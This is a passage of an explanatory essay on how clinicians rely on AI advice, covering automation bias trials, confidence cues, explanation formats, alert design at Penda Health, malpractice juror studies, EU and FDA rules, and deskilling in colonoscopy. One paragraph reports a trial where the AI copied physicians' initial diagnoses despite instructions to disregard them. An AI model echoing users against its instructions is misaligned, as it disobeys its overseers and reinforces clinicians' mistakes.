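The essay's evidence about patients is weaker. Most of it comes from vignettes and simulations, and some comparisons put physicians at a disadvantage. In one, an AI system correctly diagnosed difficult cases about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the essay also relies on the gap that Goh and colleagues found between GPT-4 alone and physicians using it. But Goh and colleagues took the same result to suggest that better training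 and software could help physicians use the model well.

One of the essay's examples, a 2023 randomized trial, did involve real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The AI may have succeeded partly because it could adjust doses more often than a clinic could. That is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the AI made better judgments.

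Two of the four essayists also have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. That is a reason to check their choice of evidence, but it does not make the argument wrong.

Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, urges caution based on medicine's long experience of trying to improve care. Researchers in quality improvement distinguish what clinicians do from what happens to patients, and a correct diagnosis helps only if the right treatment follows. Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, reports that the American Medical Association and five specialty societies also objected, saying such claims diminish physicians' expertise. This objection concerns respect for the profession and does not answer the evidence on accuracy. The physician Vinay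 Prasad describes an angry response to the essay but finds its central claim entirely possible.

The essay excludes radiology from its argument, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. A hospital could similarly let AI decide the cases it handles reliably and send the rest to clinicians.

Suppose an AI is right in 98 percent of 800 routine cases and 70 percent of 200 difficult ones, and clinicians misjudge its advice at the same rates as in the table. Of the 1,000 decisions, 862 will be correct if clinicians review every case, 924 if the AI decides every case, and 934 if the AI decides the routine cases and clinicians review the difficult ones.

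The gain depends on knowing which cases are routine and on the AI staying accurate. If new equipment or a different mix of patients lowered the AI's accuracy on the routine cases to 75 percent, it would get 600 of them right on its own, compared with 620 if clinicians reviewed them. The hospital would discover the drop only if someone kept checking a sample of the cases the AI decided alone.

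## Ways to help clinicians judge AI advice

A good remedy for automation bias reduces how often clinicians accept wrong advice without increasing how often they reject correct advice. Telling them to distrust everything an AI produces makes them reject both kinds more often. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and a warning cuts the share of wrong advice that clinicians accept from 60 to 40 percent. That prevents two errors. But if the warning also raises the share of correct advice they reject from 10 to 15 percent, it causes 4.5 new ones. Many trials report only an overall score, which can hide this trade-off.

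### A traffic light for each recommendation

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a safeguard in 2026, after the same team found that planted errors misled AI-trained physicians. In the new study, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a colored light for each recommendation.

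The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues might recover about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different models and physicians.

The 7.6 points are an average over all six vignettes. A gain of 15 points on the flawed vignettes and none on the others would produce roughly this average, but so would a gain of 20 points on the flawed vignettes and a loss of 5 on the others. In the second scenario, the cues would have made physicians worse at using correct advice. The trial also tested the two cues only together, so its results can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure.

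According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the color of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is higher but below 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent. A single rating of 99 rules out green, so a lot of correct advice will probably get an orange light. Physicians might then doubt good recommendations or learn to ignore the color.

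A larger risk is that the models share an error. Suppose each one misses 10 percent of wrong recommendations. All three will miss only 1 in 1,000 if they fail independently, but they could all miss as many as 1 in 10 if they learned the same mistake from similar training data. A physician who then treats their agreement as three separate opinions would count the same evidence more than once, as the Danish physicians did with the dipstick.

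One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, was also the model that gave the advice. It is less likely to detect its own errors than errors that researchers inserted into its answer, so testing with inserted errors probably made the light look more useful than it would be in a hospital.

### Explanations that a reader can check

Early tests with medical images were discouraging for the many researchers who hoped that explanations would help clinicians catch an AI's errors. In a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the AI did not significantly reduce the harm from these predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5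 to 87.7 percent when they saw the AI's prediction. When they also saw a heat map, it was 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain.

A heat map can expose an error if it highlights something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of the image. But if it highlights the tumor, the clinician still doesn't know why the software called it malignant.

Language models can produce written explanations for their advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 real cases from images and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

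| Format of the advice | Accuracy of the AI's leading diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Share of wrong leading diagnoses that radiologists gave too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Where the table gives a range, the two figures are for cases with a sound explanation and cases with a faulty one.

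Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column offers little support for this, because radiologists' diagnoses matched wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. Some of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct, but it had no significant advantage in cases where all three formats gave correct advice or all three gave wrong advice.

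Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, although doctors are taught to consider alternatives. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis appeared lower on the list. Radiologists still often gave GPT-4's first choice as their answer. The list may have looked thorough enough that they felt less need to think of alternatives themselves. The cases with wrong advice also differed between formats, so harder cases may explain some of the gap.

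An explanation is most useful when it contains a claim that the reader can check against other information. In a trial reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), one physician noticed that the AI had listed a fever, although the vignette gave a temperature of 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. If the explanation is only that the findings are "typical" of a disease, the reader has nothing to check and may simply find the diagnosis more persuasive. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) cites earlier research indicating that explanations help mainly when they let users verify an answer, and that they can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

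### Who answers first

A hospital can also change when clinicians see the advice. Everett and colleagues gave 70 US physicians the vignettes and scoring system from Goh and colleagues' GPT-4 trial, in which access to the chatbot barely helped. These physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with theirs, list agreements and disagreements, and criticize each diagnosis.

In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In a second group, 43 physicians answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. The first group averaged 85 percent and the second averaged 82 percent after revisions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before seeing the AI's analysis, the second group had averaged 75 percent. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly different from either group's final score.

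Going first protected the physicians' independence less than one might expect, because the AI copied their answers even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the physician had answered first, but in only 3 percent when the AI had. An AI that repeats a physician's mistake can't correct it, and its agreement may make the physician more certain.

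A simple technical fix is to have the software send the case to the AI without the physician's answer, store the result, and show it only after the physician has committed to an answer.

Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's second opinion and fell in 12. The AI therefore helped more often than it harmed, though some of the rise may have come from reviewing the case again. These figures don't give the two reliance rates, because a physician can keep a wrong answer by rejecting correct advice.

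Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the earlier trial to the collaborative design, because the model alone scored about the same in both. Their explanation is plausible, but only 8 percent of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* shows more clearly which errors remain. Clinicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5 percent of difficult kidney cases with AI and 37.2 percent without it. They rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions. But GPT-5 alone included the right diagnosis in 77.1 percent of cases, so clinicians seem to have missed far more diagnoses by passing over correct suggestions than by accepting wrong ones. The clinicians without AI had no other reference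 sources, which probably increased the measured benefit of AI.

Other research does not settle the best order. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case on to the other. Clinicians can still write down an initial answer before considering both, which also gives the hospital a record of what they thought before seeing the advice.

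### Interrupting only for serious concerns

Software could avoid alert fatigue by interrupting clinicians less often. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, tried this with its AI Consult tool. The tool's first version gave feedback only when clinicians asked, and they used it in about 60 percent of visits. The second version runs in the background and uses GPT-4o to check notes as the clinician enters them. A green check mark means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

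*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (about 7 fewer per 100 visits). OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze it. The raters saw only the notes, so some of the gain may reflect more complete records rather than better care.

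A later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and measured their outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result favored the tool but was not statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool.

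An alert can still greatly help an individual clinician. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, credited AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Such cases may be too rare to change an average over thousands of mostly minor illnesses. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

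Their review of 1,000 red alerts comes closer to measuring reliance. Experts judged 918 of the alerts wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 289 of those must have been partial responses, because full acceptances and full refusals together made up only 427 cases.

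Reviewing only red alerts leaves out the cases where the tool raised no alert. In the earlier study, physician raters found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits where the tool's final treatment signal was red and in 34 percent of those where it was green. A clinician who reads the green check mark as approval could make an error of omission. The tool would be safer if clinicians understood that green means only that the software found no problem.

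The tool also had little effect on treatment errors in its first month. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent, while it stayed near 40 percent among clinicians who could not see the alerts. Such coaching and comparison reduce under-reliance when most alerts are correct, but ranking clinicians by how many alerts they clear gives them a reason to follow wrong ones.

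*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a stricter filter proposed by the radiologist and AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar. The AI would read the cases where it is confident, and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they were unsure. This would spare them the uncertain predictions that made radiologists' decisions worse. However, a clinician who was confident but wrong would not see advice that could have helped.

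### What training can and cannot do

The AI-trained physicians in both ChatGPT trials with planted errors still had room for improvement, but neither trial had an untrained group to show how much the training had helped. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 physicians were trained before being randomly assigned access to a language model. A proper test would randomly assign the training itself, then give both groups a mixture of correct and wrong advice. If the trained physicians rejected more of both, the training would have made them more suspicious of AI advice without making them better at judging it.

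Practice with real errors may teach clinicians more than a lecture, though this is also untested. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then used a chatbot in a web application. A hospital could build similar sessions around its own software and include mistakes the software has made. Staff would learn where that system fails, which is more useful than knowing only that AI can be wrong.

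### Measuring both reliance rates in a hospital

A hospital cannot learn whether its staff rely on AI appropriately by asking them. In Rehman's survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, people who trusted their AI more were also more likely to report that their trust matched its performance. Someone who trusts a poor system too much could also report that their trust matches its performance.

The hospital would need to record the clinician's initial view, the AI's advice and the final decision, then find out which advice was correct. Reviewers can't check every case, and checking only the cases where clinicians overrode the AI would miss every wrong recommendation that clinicians accepted. For example, clinicians might accept the AI's advice in 9,000 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, and reviewers might check 200 acceptances and 200 overrides.

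| | Cases | AI wrong in the sample | Estimated correct advice | Estimated wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 9,000 | 6 of 200 | 8,730 | 270 |
| **Overridden** | 1,000 | 50 of 200 | 750 | 250 |

Clinicians rejected an estimated 750 of 9,480 correct recommendations, an under-reliance rate of about 8 percent. They accepted an estimated 270 of 520 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of about 52 percent. The over-reliance rate is much less certain because it is based on only six errors among the acceptances in the sample. The true rate could plausibly be from about 33 to 70 percent, so the hospital would have to review many more acceptances to tell whether a new safeguard had reduced it.

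Reviewers should judge each case before they see the AI's advice, or it may sway them too. Even then, they will disagree with each other. In Penda's 2025 study, pairs of physicians agreed on whether a visit contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance. Biopsies, repeat scans and later diagnoses are better standards where they exist.

To find out whether the AI caused a wrong decision, the hospital also needs to know what clinicians do without it. Penda ran its tool in *shadow mode* for half of its clinicians, so the software recorded its advice but did not display it. By doing the same during a rollout, a hospital could compare how often clinicians make the same mistakes as the AI with and without seeing its advice. Cusacovich and colleagues made this comparison in simulated consultations.

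Clinicians can also record why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms with AI and gave a reason for each change. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. A hospital that saw many changes attributed to trust in the AI would have reason to check whether its clinicians were still examining the images themselves.

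## How liability, rules and loss of skill affect reliance in medicine

A radiologist who changes a reading to match an AI's may trust the software, or may only fear having to explain the disagreement in court, so reliance doesn't always reflect trust. Better explanations might correct a mistaken opinion of the software, but they would do little to reduce the fear of blame.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

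Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested whether radiologists have reason to be afraid. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in one of two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died. Each juror read one of five versions of the case and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results.

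| What jurors read about the AI | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged the problem, the radiologist fared 16.6 points worse than with no AI in the brain-bleed case (p = 0.01) and 13.5 points worse in the lung-cancer case. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist did not significantly help the defense.

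In the brain-bleed case, telling jurors that half of the AI's flags are wrong removed the penalty. In the lung-cancer case, it lowered the share of jurors siding with the plaintiff by only 5.6 percentage points, and with about 136 jurors in each group, a drop that small could easily be due to chance. Baird and colleagues suggest that jurors are more forgiving when reminded that AI is imperfect. Some jurors may also have misread the error rate and thought a flag was no better than a guess. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, a flag that is right half the time raises the chance of a bleed from 10 to 50 percent, which is a good reason to look again.

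The radiologist's workflow also affects how people judge liability. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up in which 282 people judged the brain-bleed case. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, 74.7 percent sided with the plaintiff, compared with 52.9 percent when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. The experiment can't show whether participants gave credit for the second look or for the independent first opinion. Either way, having clinicians read a scan before they see the AI's output might help protect them in court, if they have time to read it twice.

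These jurors answered one question about a short text, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. Court records are also limited evidence because, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, most malpractice cases settle out of court.

An earlier experiment on treatment decisions also found that jurors favor doctors who follow AI. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes how 2,000 US adults judged a physician who accepted or rejected AI advice to give standard or nonstandard care. According to HealthExec, people assigned less liability when the physician gave standard care and when the physician followed the AI. A physician who rejected nonstandard advice and gave standard care received only the first of these reductions.

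Legal scholars had expected the standard of care to matter most. HealthExec reports that W. Nicholson Price and colleagues thought physicians would be able to cite AI advice in their defense well before courts held them liable for rejecting it. The mock juries suggest that physicians may already risk liability for rejecting AI advice, at least when the AI was right.

### Why following every flag would harm patients

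A lawsuit over a rejected AI flag arises only when the flag was right. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of bleeding inside the skull, shows how unrepresentative of rejected flags those cases can be. The AI wrongly flagged 12.65 percent of scans without a bleed, while radiologists wrongly flagged 0.17 percent. Radiologists missed about 1 percent of the bleeds, and the AI caught all of those.

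Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. At these rates, the AI flags about 96 of those scans and about 114 scans without a bleed. Radiologists reject roughly 114 of these flags and are wrong about one of them. If they accepted every flag to avoid lawsuits, they would catch one more bleed and wrongly report more than 110. In a suspected stroke, a false report of bleeding can keep a patient from getting a clot-dissolving drug.

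Bernstein's jurors considered only one case, in which a radiologist wrongly rejected the AI's advice. They did not judge a radiologist who harmed a patient by following a false flag, so the legal incentive to agree with the AI may be less one-sided than it looks. Baird nevertheless thinks that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients have extra scans and anxiety as a result.

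Fear of lawsuits could also make overreliance harder to measure. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A hospital could calculate its reliance rates from these records, but a plaintiff's lawyer could also use them to show that a radiologist overruled a correct flag.

### Who should be liable

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended when it injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required the product's use. The AMA's example is a plausible treatment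 recommendation that is based on incomplete laboratory results and that the physician may be unable to check.

Contracts can also move the risk onto doctors. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the AMA's framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover the other's losses.

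There is also a good case for keeping clinicians responsible. The clinician is often the only person who sees both the patient and the advice, and automation bias seems to vary with how accountable people are. Blanket immunity from liability would protect even a physician who accepted every recommendation without reading it. The AMA itself wants physicians to stay in charge, and it is hard to defend giving them final authority over a decision without some responsibility for it. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said in June that AI "cannot replace physician judgment", according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).

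A legal shield for physicians who use a product "as intended" would protect very few of them if the instructions require a review of every recommendation, because a lawyer could present almost any missed error as a failure to review. A fairer test would be whether a careful physician, with the information and time available, could have caught the error. Developers and hospitals would then be liable for the errors that only they could have prevented, which would give them a reason to fix the software or allow more time for checking.

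Current attitudes differ from this. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Johns Hopkins researchers found people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 percent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a harmful AI outcome, and another 41 percent favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

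### What European and US rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias.

These requirements did not yet apply in December 2026 because a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The second group includes medical devices, according to HaystackID's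 *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* (2026).

Article 14 may have less direct effect on medical devices than its text suggests. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the European Commission can now limit the Act's requirements where other laws already have similar ones. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the medical device rules the main framework.

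In the United States, a 2016 law exempts decision support software from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify, so the AI in the mock-jury cases would remain a regulated device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the fourth criterion is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

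The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on January 6, 2026. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, the agency still regulates software for time-critical decisions and warns that automation bias is a particular danger when time is short. Law firms emphasize different parts of the revision. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review, while Faegre Drinker (2026) sees more emphasis on transparency and independent review. Both can be right, because clinicians have to do more of the checking when the agency checks fewer products in advance.

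The fourth criterion concerns what the software is designed to let clinicians review, but they may not do that review. In November the FDA was still considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Such a framework would not cover medical AI that does not count as a device.

### Whether awareness of a bias is enough

Awareness alone is probably a weak safeguard, since errors planted in a chatbot's advice misled even physicians trained to evaluate it critically.

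One reason is that checking takes time. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' workload, and that clinicians may review its output less carefully to get that benefit. A doctor who knows about automation bias may still have only two minutes for each scan. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, argues that hospitals should assume the bias will occur and make verification mandatory.

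Knowing that people defer to machines too readily also does not remove the risk of liability. A radiologist who knows this and is sure that an AI's flag is false may still order another scan because of what a jury might think. To change that, a hospital could promise to defend staff who record a sound reason for overruling the AI.

### Colonoscopies after the arrival of AI

Clinicians can oversee AI only if they keep the skill to do the work themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies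 in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 procedures to 22.4 percent of 648. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. After adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower after the centers introduced AI.

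A before-and-after study can't show that AI caused this, because something else may have changed at the same time, such as the patients, staff or workload. The study had no comparison group of doctors who continued to work without AI over the same months.

The effect of age shows roughly how large such a change would have to be. The odds of an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger patients. If doctors found adenomas in 35 percent of older patients and 13 percent of younger ones, the share of older patients would have to drop from 70 to 43 percent to produce the whole fall. The researchers adjusted for age, so age is an unlikely explanation. An unmeasured difference between the two periods could explain the fall, but it would need to have about as large an effect.

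Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, and so searched less actively when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues describe an effect on the doctors' behavior. The difference matters because a reminder might restore attention within a day, while a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

Published replies to the study include letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and from Levartovsky and Kopylov. Levartovsky and Kopylov cite a review of automation bias and research on serrated polyps, growths that can also lead to cancer but are not included in the adenoma rate.

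Other evidence suggests that using AI may not erode doctors' skills. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings "a reassuring signal". Both results could be correct if the effect depends on how doctors use the software. A doctor who searches before looking at the AI's marks gets feedback on what they missed, while one who waits for the marks gets little practice at searching. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test them all without it.

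### How lost skill hides behind working software

A hospital that measures only the combined results of doctors and AI may not notice that its doctors are losing skill. Suppose an AI marks 90 percent of adenomas, and the doctor accepts every correct mark and finds 70 percent of those the AI misses. The table shows the share of adenomas found if the doctor's own detection rate then drops from 70 to 55 percent.

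| | Doctor finds 70% unaided | Doctor finds 55% unaided |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks 90% of adenomas | 97% | 95.5% |
| AI marks 60% after a faulty update | 88% | 82% |
| AI is switched off | 70% | 55% |

While the AI works well, the total falls by only 1.5 points, although missed adenomas rise by half. The doctor's loss of skill becomes obvious only when the software gets worse or stops working, which is when the hospital most needs that skill.

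Losing skill can also increase reliance. AHRQ gives the example of a radiologist who gradually loses confidence in reading images without AI. If people use a machine when they trust it more than themselves, this radiologist will defer to the AI more often even if their opinion of it stays the same. They will then get even less practice, and may remain legally responsible for catching errors as they become less able to see them.

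Hospitals could detect the problem early by having doctors do some procedures without AI and tracking the results, as the Polish centers did. Patients in those procedures would miss any benefit the AI offers. That benefit may have been small in Poland, where detection with AI was not significantly higher than before the software arrived, according to a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2025).
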